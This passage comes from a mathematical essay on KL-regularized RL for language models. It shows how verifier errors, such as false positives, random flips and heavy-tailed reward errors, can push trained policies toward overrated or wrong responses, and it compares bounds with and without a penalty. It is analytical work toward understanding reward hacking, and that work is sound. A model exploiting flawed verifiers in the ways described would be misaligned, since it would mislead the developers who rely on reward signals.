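As β shrinks to zero, this probability goes to zero and the softmax optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, π0 conditioned on the verifier accepting. We can sample from the filtered model by drawing responses from π0 and discarding those that fail. Dymetman's Theorem 3.1 shows that the total variation distance between the softmax optimum and the filtered model equals the rejection probability above. If π0 passes half the time, the distance is 0.27 with β = 1 and less than 0.0001 with β = 0.1.

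How small β must be depends on how often π0 already passes. Dymetman calculates that for the optimum to pass 90% of the time, β must be 0.45 if π0 passes half the time and 0.23 if π0 passes 10% of the time.

The filtered model is also the policy closest to π0 among all those that never fail. For any policy q that uses only accepted responses,

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖filtered model) + log(1/a)

The last term is the same for every such q, so the KL divergence is smallest when q is the filtered model. All these candidates earn a reward of 1 and differ only in their KL penalty, so the regularized optimum approaches the filtered model as the penalty's weight goes to zero.

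By the theorem, the KL divergence of the filtered model from the softmax optimum goes to zero as β does. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite for every positive β, because the softmax optimum gives some probability to rejected responses, which have zero probability under the filtered model. An ordinary language model also always gives some rejected response a positive probability, so its KL divergence from the filtered model is infinite, and developers cannot train it by minimizing that divergence.

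### Dymetman's five-response example

A small case makes the difference between a tiny β and zero concrete. There are five responses, to which π0 gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The verifier accepts the first three, so a is 0.5 and the filtered model doubles their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Dymetman compares four policies:

- the filtered model
- a policy that always gives the first response
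- a policy that follows the filtered model 93% of the time and otherwise gives a rejected response
- a lopsided policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.01

Their scores under Vβ follow directly from the definition.

| Policy | Accepted | Distance from filtered model | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.01 | Score, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0 | 0.931 | 0.993 | 1 |
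| Always the first response | 100% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 93% filtered model | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 | 0.93 |
| Lopsided | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 | 0.98 |

The filtered model scores β log 5, or about 1.6β, higher than the policy that always gives the first response. This gap shrinks with β and disappears only when β is exactly zero. Dymetman concludes more generally that the order of operations matters. The filtered model scores higher than any other policy if we compare them before letting β shrink, but it ties with every other policy that never fails if we set β to zero first.

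The ranking of the imperfect policies changes as β decreases. With β = 0.1, the policy that mostly follows the filtered model beats the lopsided one. Below about β = 0.064, the order reverses because the lopsided policy fails less often, even though it is much further from the filtered model. With β = 0.01, always giving the first response beats both. The ranking matters if a network cannot represent the filtered model.

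### A vanishing penalty and no penalty are different problems

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for decision problems with many steps. If there are finitely many states and actions, and some unregularized optimal policy has a finite total KL divergence from the reference policy, then the regularized optimal policies converge as the penalty shrinks to zero. Their limit is the unregularized optimal policy with the smallest total KL divergence.

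They also show that the limit depends on how the penalty is removed. In their alternative scheme, the penalty used to compute the action values shrinks faster than the one used to turn those values into a policy. In each state, the limit is then the reference policy restricted to the best actions. This policy generally differs from the ordinary limit and keeps more variety among actions.

Suppose π0 starts a response with either of two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and that 90% of continuations pass after the first token and 10% after the second. The filtered model starts with the first token 90% of the time. The alternative scheme keeps both tokens at 50%, since either can still lead to a pass, and then avoids failing continuations. Both policies always pass, so they score equally under V0.

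The filtered model breaks ties by dividing the probability among tied responses in proportion to π0. Like every other tie-breaking rule, this one can't remove the jump. Each softmax optimum is continuous in the reward, but the limit of these optima as β goes to zero is not.

Adding a bonus of 0.001 to the first response in Dymetman's example shows how the jump forms. The filtered model for the original verdicts gives that response a probability of 20%.

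| β | Probability of the first response, with the bonus |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.2% |
| 0.01 | 21.6% |
| 0.001 | 40.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.98% |
| 0 | 100% |

The optimum stays close to the filtered model while β is much larger than the bonus, and is almost the same as with no penalty once β is much smaller. A β of 0.001 is tiny compared with the one-point difference between pass and fail, but large enough to keep an error of 0.0001 from determining which correct answers the policy gives.

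## Which guarantees are lost at zero KL and which survive

The optimal policy can jump without losing much reward. When two correct answers tie and a tiny error breaks the tie, the policy changes completely, but its answers are still correct. Without a KL penalty, an error that is small on every response therefore has a limited effect on the policy's reward, though it can change everything else about the responses by any amount.

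### The two guarantees that survive

Replacing r with r̃ changes each policy's expected reward by that policy's average of d, whose size is at most the largest |d|. The highest attainable expected reward therefore changes by at most the largest |d|, so it is 1-Lipschitz in the reward. The same is true of the highest value of Vβ, because the penalty doesn't depend on the reward. This bound is the one-step case of Xu's bound on the values of tokens, whose constant 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 when γ is zero.

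The designer cares more about the intended reward that the policy earns after training on the mistaken one. Let y* be a best response under r and ŷ a best response under r̃. Then

r(y*) − r(ŷ) = [ r̃(y*) − r̃(ŷ) ] + [ d(ŷ) − d(y*) ] ≤ s

because the first bracket is never positive and the second is at most the span. The bound holds for every ŷ that is best under r̃, so it also holds for every mixture of them. An argmax optimum for the mistaken reward therefore loses at most s of intended reward, however far it is from the argmax optimum for the intended one.

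### The price of the penalty

The corresponding bound for the softmax optimum is worse. Let b be the probability that π0 gives to the set of responses with the highest intended reward. Conditioning π0 on that set produces a policy that earns the highest intended reward and has a KL divergence of log(1/b) from π0. The softmax optimum p̃ scores at least as well as this policy on r̃ minus the penalty. Switching from r̃ back to r changes the comparison by at most s, so

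loss of intended reward under p̃ ≤ s + β log(1/b)

The second term bounds the reward lost in exchange for continuity. At β = 0.1, it is 0.07 if π0 already gives a best response half the time, but 1.4 if π0 does so once in a million attempts, which is more than the whole range of a pass/fail reward. The actual loss in the one-in-a-million case is also large. Even with a perfect verifier, the softmax optimum passes only 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1, although it passes 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. This is a good reason to use a small KL coefficient, or none, on hard problems.

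No policy can earn more reward than the softmax optimum at the same or a smaller KL divergence, because it would then score higher under Vβ, which the softmax optimum maximizes. The softmax optima for different values of β therefore trace the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives this frontier exactly, without structural assumptions about the language model or the reward. In its experiments, best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, stays close to the whole frontier.

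### Behaviour that the reward doesn't mention

With a KL penalty, the average of any quantity f(y) moves by at most s/(4β) times the span of f, as proved earlier. This bound covers quantities that nobody considered when designing the reward, such as the tone of an explanation or the number of comments in a program.

Without a penalty, no such bound exists when responses tie for the highest reward. Adding a bonus of any ε > 0 to one of them makes it the only optimal response, so errors with a span of ε can move the average of f anywhere between its smallest and largest values among the tied responses. If the tied responses are programs that pass a test suite and range from 20 to 400 lines, an error of one part in a billion can determine whether the average length is 20 lines or 400.

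The guarantee on intended reward doesn't prevent this, because both programs pass. It covers only quantities that the reward determines, such as the pass rate. A developer can extend it to another quantity by adding a term for it to the reward, such as a length penalty, but has to know in advance which quantities matter.

If the best response's reward exceeded every other response's by more than s, every behaviour would stay exactly the same, but a pass/fail reward gives all accepted responses the same reward.

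### Rare events

A bound on averages does little to limit the probability of rare, very bad events. Suppose the softmax optimum for the intended reward writes a program that deletes the user's files once in a million responses. With s = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the total variation bound alone would allow a reward error to raise that rate to about 5%. The earlier bound on probability ratios, a factor of exp(s/β), keeps it below 1.3 in a million.

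At β = 0, the probability of such a program can go from zero to one, an increase that no finite factor bounds. If the program passes the tests and ties with the safe programs, a tiny bonus for some feature of its code is enough to cause this.

For rare events, most of the guarantee can be lost even at a small positive β. If the error has a span of 1, as when the verifier accepts a wrong response outright, the factor at β = 0.1 is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of 2.2%. Below β = 0.072, the bound for that event exceeds 1 and no longer restricts it. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, the bound restricts a one-in-a-million event only if the span is below 0.014.

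### Errors that are small only on average

Let δ = Σ π0(y)|d(y)| be the average error under π0, which developers can estimate from samples before training. A KL penalty carries a small δ over to the trained policy, because it limits how much more likely any response can become. Let R be the larger of the ranges of r and r̃, where the range is the highest reward minus the lowest. The normalizing constant Z is at least exp(min r/β), so

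p(y) / π0(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z ≤ exp(R/β)

and the same holds for p̃. The average size of the error under either policy is therefore at most δ exp(R/β).

This yields a bound on the lost reward. The policy p̃ scores at least as well as p under r̃, and switching back to r lowers each policy's score by its average of d. Hence

Vβ(p) − Vβ(p̃) ≤ Σ p̃(y) d(y) − Σ p(y) d(y) ≤ 2δ exp(R/β)

In total, p̃ loses at most β log(1/b) + 2δ exp(R/β) of intended reward. Raising β increases the first term, which comes from the penalty, but reduces the second, which bounds the effect of the reward error. For pass/fail rewards with b = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, the bound is lowest, at about 0.09, when β is near 0.12.

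Without a penalty, the best general bound on the loss is the average error δ divided by the smallest probability π0 gives any response, because the errors on y* and ŷ both contribute to δ, each weighted by at least that probability. The bound is finite, so an average error of exactly zero guarantees no loss. But a response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10^−301. The bound is then useful only if δ is about that small, and no test on samples can measure such a small average error.

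A single overrated response shows the difference. Suppose a worthless response has a probability of one in a million under π0, and the scorer gives it 1 instead of 0. The scorer correctly gives every other response 0.8. The average error under π0 is one in a million, and a developer who checks 10,000 samples has only a 1% chance of seeing the mistake.

| β | Probability of the overrated response | Intended reward |
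|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00012% | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 0.00074% | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 2.2% | 0.783 |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 |

The average error under π0 is the same in every row. The optimum switches to the overrated response near β = 0.0145, which is that response's reward advantage, 0.2, divided by log(1,000,000).

### A single best policy

For each β above zero, Vβ has exactly one maximizer, p, so two training runs that fully optimized it would produce the same policy, even with different random seeds or optimizers. If a policy q scores η below the maximum, then KL(q‖p) = η/β, and by Pinsker's inequality its total variation distance from p is at most √(η/(2β)). Nearly optimal policies are therefore close to p, but this guarantee weakens as β shrinks. For η = 0.001, the bound is 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.71 at β = 0.001.

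At β = 0, two policies with the same perfect score can have no response in common, so a safety evaluation of one doesn't apply to the other.

The table collects the results, including those whose proofs are in earlier sections.

| Guarantee | With a KL penalty | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the best attainable score | At most the largest error | At most the largest error |
| Loss of intended reward | s + β log(1/b) | s |
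| Change in the average of any behaviour f | s/(4β) times the span of f | No bound when responses tie |
| Growth of a rare event's probability | Factor of exp(s/β) | No finite factor |
| Loss of intended reward, given average error δ under π0 | β log(1/b) + 2δ exp(R/β) | δ divided by the smallest probability under π0 |
| Number of optimal policies | One | Infinitely many when responses tie |

### Robustness against an adversary

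The earlier interpretation of the penalty as an adversary explains the benefit of regularization without relying on continuity. The regularized policy does best against the worst change the adversary is allowed to make to the reward.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a general version. They assume that the objective is a concave and upper semicontinuous function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. Maximizing such an objective gives the same value as a game in which the adversary picks a reward r′, the policy maximizes r′, and the adversary pays a cost that depends on r′. With a KL penalty and one prompt, the game is

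max Vβ = min over r′ of [ max r′ + β ( Σ π0(y) exp( (r(y) − r′(y))/β ) − 1 ) ]

The penalty rises exponentially as r′ falls below r. When the adversary makes its best choice, the constant reward β log Z, the right side equals β log Z, as it should.

Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized optimum is an optimal policy for the adversary's reward, but this can be true of every policy. With one prompt, the adversary's reward is constant, so every policy is optimal. Over many steps, they show that under a further condition on the cost, the reward equals V(x) minus γ times the average of V at the next state. The discounted sum of these rewards telescopes, so every policy again has the same discounted return.

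The performance guarantee in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* has more content. Suppose the adversary subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, subject to

Σ π0(y) exp( Δ(y)/β ) ≤ 1

Then every policy π earns at least Vβ(π) under the changed reward. To prove this, we can treat Δ as a reward. Its highest regularized score is β times the logarithm of the sum above, and this score is at most zero. Every policy's average of Δ is therefore at most β KL(π‖π0), the penalty that Vβ(π) already subtracts.

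This result applies directly to a mistaken reward. The policy trains on r̃, and the intended reward is r̃ minus d, so d plays the role of Δ. If d doesn't meet the condition, the same proof leaves a remainder:

intended reward of π ≥ ( reward received − β KL(π‖π0) ) − β log Σ π0(y) exp( d(y)/β )

The last term measures how much the scorer overrates responses. It lies between the average of d under π0 and the largest value of d, approaching the average when β is large and the largest value as β goes to zero. For a one-in-a-million response overrated by one point, the term is 0.002 at β = 0.1 and 0.86 at β = 0.01. The first part of the right side is the score that training maximizes, so a developer with a good enough penalty and some idea of the error can use that score to calculate a guaranteed amount of intended reward. In the limit as β goes to zero, the condition permits only errors that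 do not overrate any response.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar equivalence for an entropy bonus. They assume finite rewards and a policy that gives every action a positive probability. The allowed reward changes depend on the policy and are limited only on average over the states it visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few places. They stress that their robustness results need a relatively large entropy coefficient.

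An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward a uniform π0 have the same optimal policy, but *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* points out that their guarantees differ. The entropy bonus leaves π0 out of the condition on the adversary, so each term exp(Δ/β) has to be at most 1 and the adversary can only raise rewards. A guarantee against higher rewards does little to help a designer who worries about overrated responses. The KL penalty includes π0, which lets the adversary lower some rewards as long as it raises others.

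The guarantee holds for any policy, whether or not it came from reinforcement learning. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies it to a version of best-of-N sampling that includes a KL term. However, the guarantee covers only the reward and doesn't limit how much the policy's other behaviour changes.

### Why low average error may not be enough even with a penalty

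The factor exp(R/β) for average errors is large for most values of β in use. With a pass/fail reward, it is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and has 435 digits at β = 0.001. The table for the overrated response shows this growth is real, since a KL penalty with β = 0.01 gave the policy almost no protection.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose. The paper studies a policy trained on a fixed set of human comparisons between pairs of responses from π0. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward. A reward model learned from such data can be accurate on responses that π0 often gives and badly wrong on the rest.

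Their analysis uses a coverage coefficient, which measures how well samples from π0 represent the responses that a policy gives:

C(π) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π0(y)

The coverage coefficient C(π) equals 1 for π0 and grows as the policy moves to responses that π0 seldom gives. If m is the average of d² under π0, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of |d| under π by √(C(π)·m). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound that also depends on the squared error on the reward model's training data and a coverage coefficient that amplifies it.

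In the example, a policy that always gives the overrated response has a coverage coefficient of one million, but its KL divergence from π0 is only 13.8. At β = 0.01, its KL penalty is 0.14, less than the 0.2 of extra reward it receives. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, much more slowly than the possible damage from the error.

Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the χ² divergence, which equals C(π) − 1. The reason this works takes only a few lines. Let π̂ maximize the received reward minus β C(π), and let π* be any policy to compare it with. The intended reward that π̂ loses relative to π* is at most

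√(C(π*)·m) + √(C(π̂)·m) + β C(π*) − β C(π̂)

Since √(C(π̂)·m) is at most β C(π̂) + m/(4β), the terms that depend on π̂ contribute at most m/(4β). Choosing β = ½√(m/C(π*)) makes the total 2√(C(π*)·m). The loss is therefore small whenever π0 covers the comparison policy well, even if it covers other policies poorly.

In the example, if π* is π0, the coefficient is 0.0005 and the loss is at most 0.002. The optimal policy then gives the overrated response a probability of about 0.0002. With a KL penalty and the same coefficient, that probability is almost 1. A KL coefficient of about 0.038 would also keep the probability at 0.0002 here, but the required coefficient depends on how much the scorer overrates the response, which the developer doesn't know.

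The optimal policy still varies continuously with the reward under the χ² penalty. The earlier strong-concavity proof gives a total variation bound of s/(8β), half the constant for KL.

These results weaken one argument against removing the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues note that guarantees for greedily optimizing a learned reward depend on the coverage of the worst-covered policy. Citing work by Zhu and colleagues on linearly parameterized policies, they say that the performance of standard KL-regularized methods does too. In that setting, the penalty as commonly used may offer little more protection than having no penalty.

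### When the errors are heavy-tailed

All the bounds so far also assume that the rewards are bounded, or at least that Z is finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a case where neither holds. They write the received reward as true utility plus an error. They assume that the received reward for responses from π0 has a finite average but is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability F(t) of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They show that for every M and every ε above zero, some policy then has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε.

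The construction raises the probability of a reward above t from F(t) to c/t, for some fixed c. This adds about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/F(t)), which goes to zero as t grows because log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t in a heavy tail. Since c can be any number, Vβ has no maximum for any β. The softmax optimum doesn't exist, because Z is infinite.

If utility is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from π0 approaches zero has an average utility that approaches π0's. It can therefore receive an enormous reward while being no better than the model that training started from. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of utility. For language models, it relies on each token having a deterministic effect and on the reward depending only on the finished text.

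With finitely many responses, rewards are bounded, so the tail cannot strictly be heavy, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. But a bounded error can have a similar effect if it is very large compared with β. Suppose the scorer overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1,000 points. Giving that response 1% of the time adds about 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Even with β = 10, the penalty is 0.8. Pass/fail rewards cannot have errors this large, because no response scores above 1.

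Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary model-written text looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, though scores for random tokens left some doubt about the larger model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of about 13, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. Better search methods might find worse cases, but these tests gave no evidence of errors heavy-tailed enough for the theorem to apply.

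Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility grows without limit as β shrinks to zero if utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, utility has no upper limit, and the received reward has a continuous distribution. In practice, they say, independence seems to fail, and an unbiased error is not a sufficient substitute. In their counterexample, utility is normally distributed, and the scorer makes errors only on responses of middling quality, with an average error of zero at each quality level. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds middling responses with lucky errors. (They give the limiting utility as 0. The calculation actually puts it at 1, the upper edge of the middling band, but either way it stops growing.)

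Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to the heavy-tail problem by replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1:

Dα(π‖π0) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ π0(y) ( π(y)/π0(y) )^α

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders give more weight to responses whose probability has grown by a large factor. At order 2, the divergence is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C(π). If this divergence is limited, the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound limits the average error whenever d² has a finite average under π0, which is true of many heavy-tailed errors. In the example with 1,000 points, the order-2 divergence is 4.6, while the KL divergence is 0.08.

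Zhang and colleagues prove finite reward bounds at a fixed Rényi divergence for tails where the probability of exceeding t is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. They compared Rényi and KL penalties under artificially heavy-tailed rewards and under token-level attacks on the reward. In both settings, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept the received reward closer to a trusted one than a KL penalty did.

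## What wrong pass/fail verdicts do to each optimum

A wrong pass/fail verdict changes the reward by a full point. If the verifier makes only false positives or only false negatives on a problem, the error has a span of 1. If it makes both, some responses gain a point and others lose one, so the span is 2. A better verifier makes fewer mistakes, but the span shrinks only when the verifier stops making one kind of mistake entirely on that problem.

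The general bound on the softmax optimum is then nearly empty. With s = 1, it is tanh(1/(4β)).

| β | Bound on total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 |
| 0.04 | 0.99999 |
| 0.001 | 1 minus about 10^−217 |

The last two rows use the KL coefficients of *DeepSeekMath* (0.04) and R1-Zero (0.001). DeepSeekMath's reward came from a learned model, so the 0.04 row shows what wrong verdicts from a pass/fail verifier could do at the same setting. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives 0.001 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. R1-Zero's reward adds a format score to the accuracy score with equal weight, but a wrong accuracy verdict still shifts the total by a full accuracy score.

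The penalty in the R1-Zero run was even weaker than its coefficient of 0.001 would make it with a fixed reference, because the reference policy was replaced every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum within each 400-step stretch, each stretch would reweight the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). After 26 stretches, the policy would be the softmax optimum for the original reference with β = 0.001/26, or about 0.00004.

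A penalty strong enough to make the bound useful would prevent most of the learning. To keep the bound below 0.1, β has to be about 2.5. If π0 answers correctly 30% of the time, the softmax optimum at that β does so only 39% of the time, even with a perfect verifier.

The bound describes the worst possible error of a given span, but many errors do far less damage. For pass/fail rewards, we can calculate an error's effect exactly.

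### Consistent false positives

Suppose the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response. Under π0, let p be the total probability of correct responses that it accepts, and q that of wrong responses that it accepts. The softmax optimum multiplies the weight of every accepted response by exp(1/β), so the false positives end up with a probability of

q·exp(1/β) / ( (p + q)·exp(1/β) + 1 − p − q )

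As β shrinks, the probability of the rejected responses falls towards zero and this share rises towards q/(p + q), the false positives' share of the filtered model. For positive p, it never exceeds that limit.

| p | q | Share at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | Limit as β goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.18% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 49.9% | 50% | 50% |
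| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.999% | 100% |

In the first row, the false positives are harmless. They move the policy by only about 0.003, although the general bound at β = 0.04 allows it to change almost completely. The change is small because π0 is 300 times as likely to give an accepted correct response as an accepted wrong one, and the softmax optimum preserves that ratio. The strength of the penalty has little to do with it.

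The same verifier can do much more harm on harder problems. If q stays at 0.001 but p falls from 0.3 to 0.0001, the limiting share of false positives rises from 0.33% to 91%. A low false-positive rate alone therefore doesn't make a verifier safe to train on, because this share depends on the size of q relative to p on each problem.

The last row covers problems where every accepted response is wrong. This can happen when the answer key is incorrect and the checker therefore rejects every correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong. They also describe language-model judges that accepted a single colon as a response. If a problem is so hard that no correct solution fits within the length limit, responses like this may be the only ones that pass.

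A KL penalty delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. At β = 0.04, any set of false positives that π0 produces more often than once in 72 billion attempts gets most of the probability if nothing else passes. At β = 0.001, a single accepted response of 1,000 tokens would get nearly all of it, even if π0 gave each token a probability of only 0.5. (A training run would never sample that response from π0, so this is a statement about the optimum only.)

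Consistent false negatives can't make a wrong response best as long as some correct response passes and no wrong one does. But they reduce p, which increases the share of any false positives. If the verifier in the first row rejects half of the correct responses, p falls to 0.15 and the limiting share doubles to 0.66%. At small β, the softmax optimum also almost never gives the correct responses that were rejected. False negatives are common. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

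### The same false positives without a penalty

At β = 0, all policies that give only accepted responses tie, so if p and q are both positive, the false positives' share in an optimal policy can be anything from 0 to 1. A false positive raises a wrong response's reward by one point, making it equal to that of the correct ones. This doesn't force the policy to change, since a policy that gives only accepted correct responses is still optimal, but a policy that is always wrong can now be optimal too.

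Any further difference in reward then determines which responses are optimal without a KL penalty. For example, R1's first reinforcement learning stage added a language consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Suppose the false positives in the first row score 0.01 higher than the correct responses on this measure, perhaps because they contain less mathematical notation. Without a penalty, every optimal policy then gives only wrong answers. With a penalty, the false positives' share rises from 0.33% to only 0.37% at β = 0.1, but to 98.7% at R1's coefficient of 0.001.

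Random false negatives can have the same effect. Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 20% of attempts at any correct response but always accepts one peculiar wrong response. The correct responses earn 0.8 on average and the wrong one earns 1, so without a penalty the wrong one is the only optimal response. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.001, where p now counts all correct responses, the softmax optimum produces the wrong response 0.7% of the time at β = 0.25, 2.4% at β = 0.1 and 33% at β = 0.04. Both errors are needed to make the wrong response the only optimal one, because the random rejections alone would lower the reward of all correct responses equally, and the false positive alone would only make the wrong response tie with the correct ones.

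### Random flips

Now suppose that all of the errors are random. The verifier accepts each wrong response with the same probability, the false-positive rate, and rejects each correct one with the same probability, the false-negative rate. As noted earlier, only the average reward for each response matters, and it is a linear function of the true verdict:

average reward = false-positive rate + J × true verdict

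where J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate. This follows because wrong responses earn the false-positive rate on average, and correct ones earn 1 minus the false-negative rate, which is higher by J.

J is Youden's index, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones.

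The constant in the formula doesn't affect either optimum, so the flips in effect multiply the true reward by J. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its argmax optimum, so the optimal policies are the same at J = 0.01 as at J = 1, and they always give a correct response. At J = 0, every policy is optimal, and when J is negative, every optimal policy always gives a wrong response.

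The softmax optimum depends on the ratio of reward to β, so multiplying the reward by J has the same effect as replacing β with β/J when J is positive. With J = 0.5, the policy behaves as if the verifier were perfect and the penalty twice as strong. If π0 succeeds with probability p, the softmax optimum succeeds with probability

p·exp(J/β) / ( p·exp(J/β) + 1 − p )

This formula also holds when J is zero or negative. For p = 0.3, it gives the following success rates.

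| J | β = 0.25 | β = 0.04 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 76% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% | anything from 0 to 100% |
| −0.1 | 22% | 3.4% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 5% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The softmax optimum is continuous in J, but it still changes whenever J does. Its success rate P changes at P(1 − P)/β per unit of J, so at β = 0.25, a loss of 0.01 in J near J = 0.5 lowers the success rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The unregularized optimum changes only when J crosses zero, where it reverses completely. Going from J = 0.01 to J = −0.01 lowers the unregularized optimum's success rate from 100% to 0%, but lowers the softmax optimum's only from 30.8% to 29.2% at β = 0.25.

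If the developer knows that J is positive on every problem and that the errors are random, training without a penalty has the better optimum, because random errors don't change it. If J might be close to zero, the penalty prevents a small mistake in judging the verifier's accuracy from reversing the result. A high average J doesn't guarantee a good optimum on every problem, because each problem has its own. A verifier with J = 0.8 on 90% of problems and J = −0.2 on the other 10% has an average J of 0.7, but the unregularized optimum always gives wrong answers on that 10%.

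J can also change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, used without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger models. At the 17% rate, J is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of correct responses.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same threshold by modelling the training process. They group responses to a prompt into correct and wrong, and derive an equation for how GRPO without a KL penalty changes the probability of a wrong response. That probability falls to zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero and rises to one if J is negative. They conclude that noise with positive J affects the rate of learning but not its final result, and estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training without noise.

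Their equation gives a larger delay late in training. Suppose both flip rates are 25%, so J = 0.5, and the model starts with a success rate of 30%. Reaching 99% then takes nearly five times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reaching 99.99% takes more than forty times as long. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts. With a perfect verifier, this standard deviation shrinks as the policy approaches a 100% success rate, which speeds up the last stage of learning. A verifier that randomly rejects correct responses keeps the verdicts varied, so learning doesn't get this speedup and the delay keeps growing.

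### Correcting for known flip rates

A developer who knows the two flip rates can undo their effect on the softmax optimum. Cai and colleagues propose a backward correction, which subtracts the false-positive rate from each verdict and divides the result by J. The corrected reward has the same average as the true verdict, so the softmax optimum is the same as with a perfect verifier. Leaving the verdicts uncorrected and multiplying β by J would produce the same optimum.

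Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which is often easier to estimate. It gives each accepted response a weight equal to that rate, and each rejected response a weight equal to the rate minus 1. The average weight is then 0 for correct responses and −J for wrong ones. They prove that the expected update points in the same direction as the update for the true reward, and note that the learning rate can absorb the factor J.

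That is true when the reward is the only term in the objective. But if the KL penalty keeps its original coefficient, the reward gap between correct and wrong responses is still J rather than 1, so the optimum is still the one for a coefficient of β/J. Raising the learning rate doesn't change this, because it scales the reward and the penalty together.

Both corrections assume that flip rates depend only on whether a response is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers violate this assumption, for instance when certain phrases make a false positive more likely. In such cases, they treat their formulas as correcting for an average error rate and leaving some bias.

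### Equal error rates with different optima

Two verifiers with the same false-positive and false-negative rates can differ greatly in the harm they do. If the errors are random, the verifier can be harmless, but if they are consistent, it can be very harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, which give J = 0.502.

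Suppose these error rates apply to a problem that π0 solves 30% of the time. If the errors are random flips, the formula above applies. If the errors are consistent, the verifier always accepts the same 33.6% of wrong responses and always rejects the same 16.2% of correct ones, measured by their probability under π0, so p is about 0.25 and q is about 0.24.

| β | Success rate, random errors | Success rate, consistent errors |
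|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76% | 51% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 52% |
| 0 | 100% | anything from 0 to 100% |

With random errors, a smaller β helps because the policy needs only a slight average advantage for correct responses. With consistent errors, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.04 gains about one percentage point, because false positives receive the same reward as correct responses. At β = 0, maximizing the objective does not guarantee correct responses.

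A developer can't distinguish these two cases from average error rates on a test set. They would have to check the same response several times, and also check whether similar wrong responses pass. Repeated checks of the same response are unnecessary for a deterministic program, such as an answer checker or a fixed test suite. Random flips can still approximate such a program if its errors are scattered unpredictably over many responses, because a model may be unable to learn which responses pass. The optimum over all policies, however, takes full account of every consistent error, whether or not a model can learn it.

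### What GRPO's normalization changes

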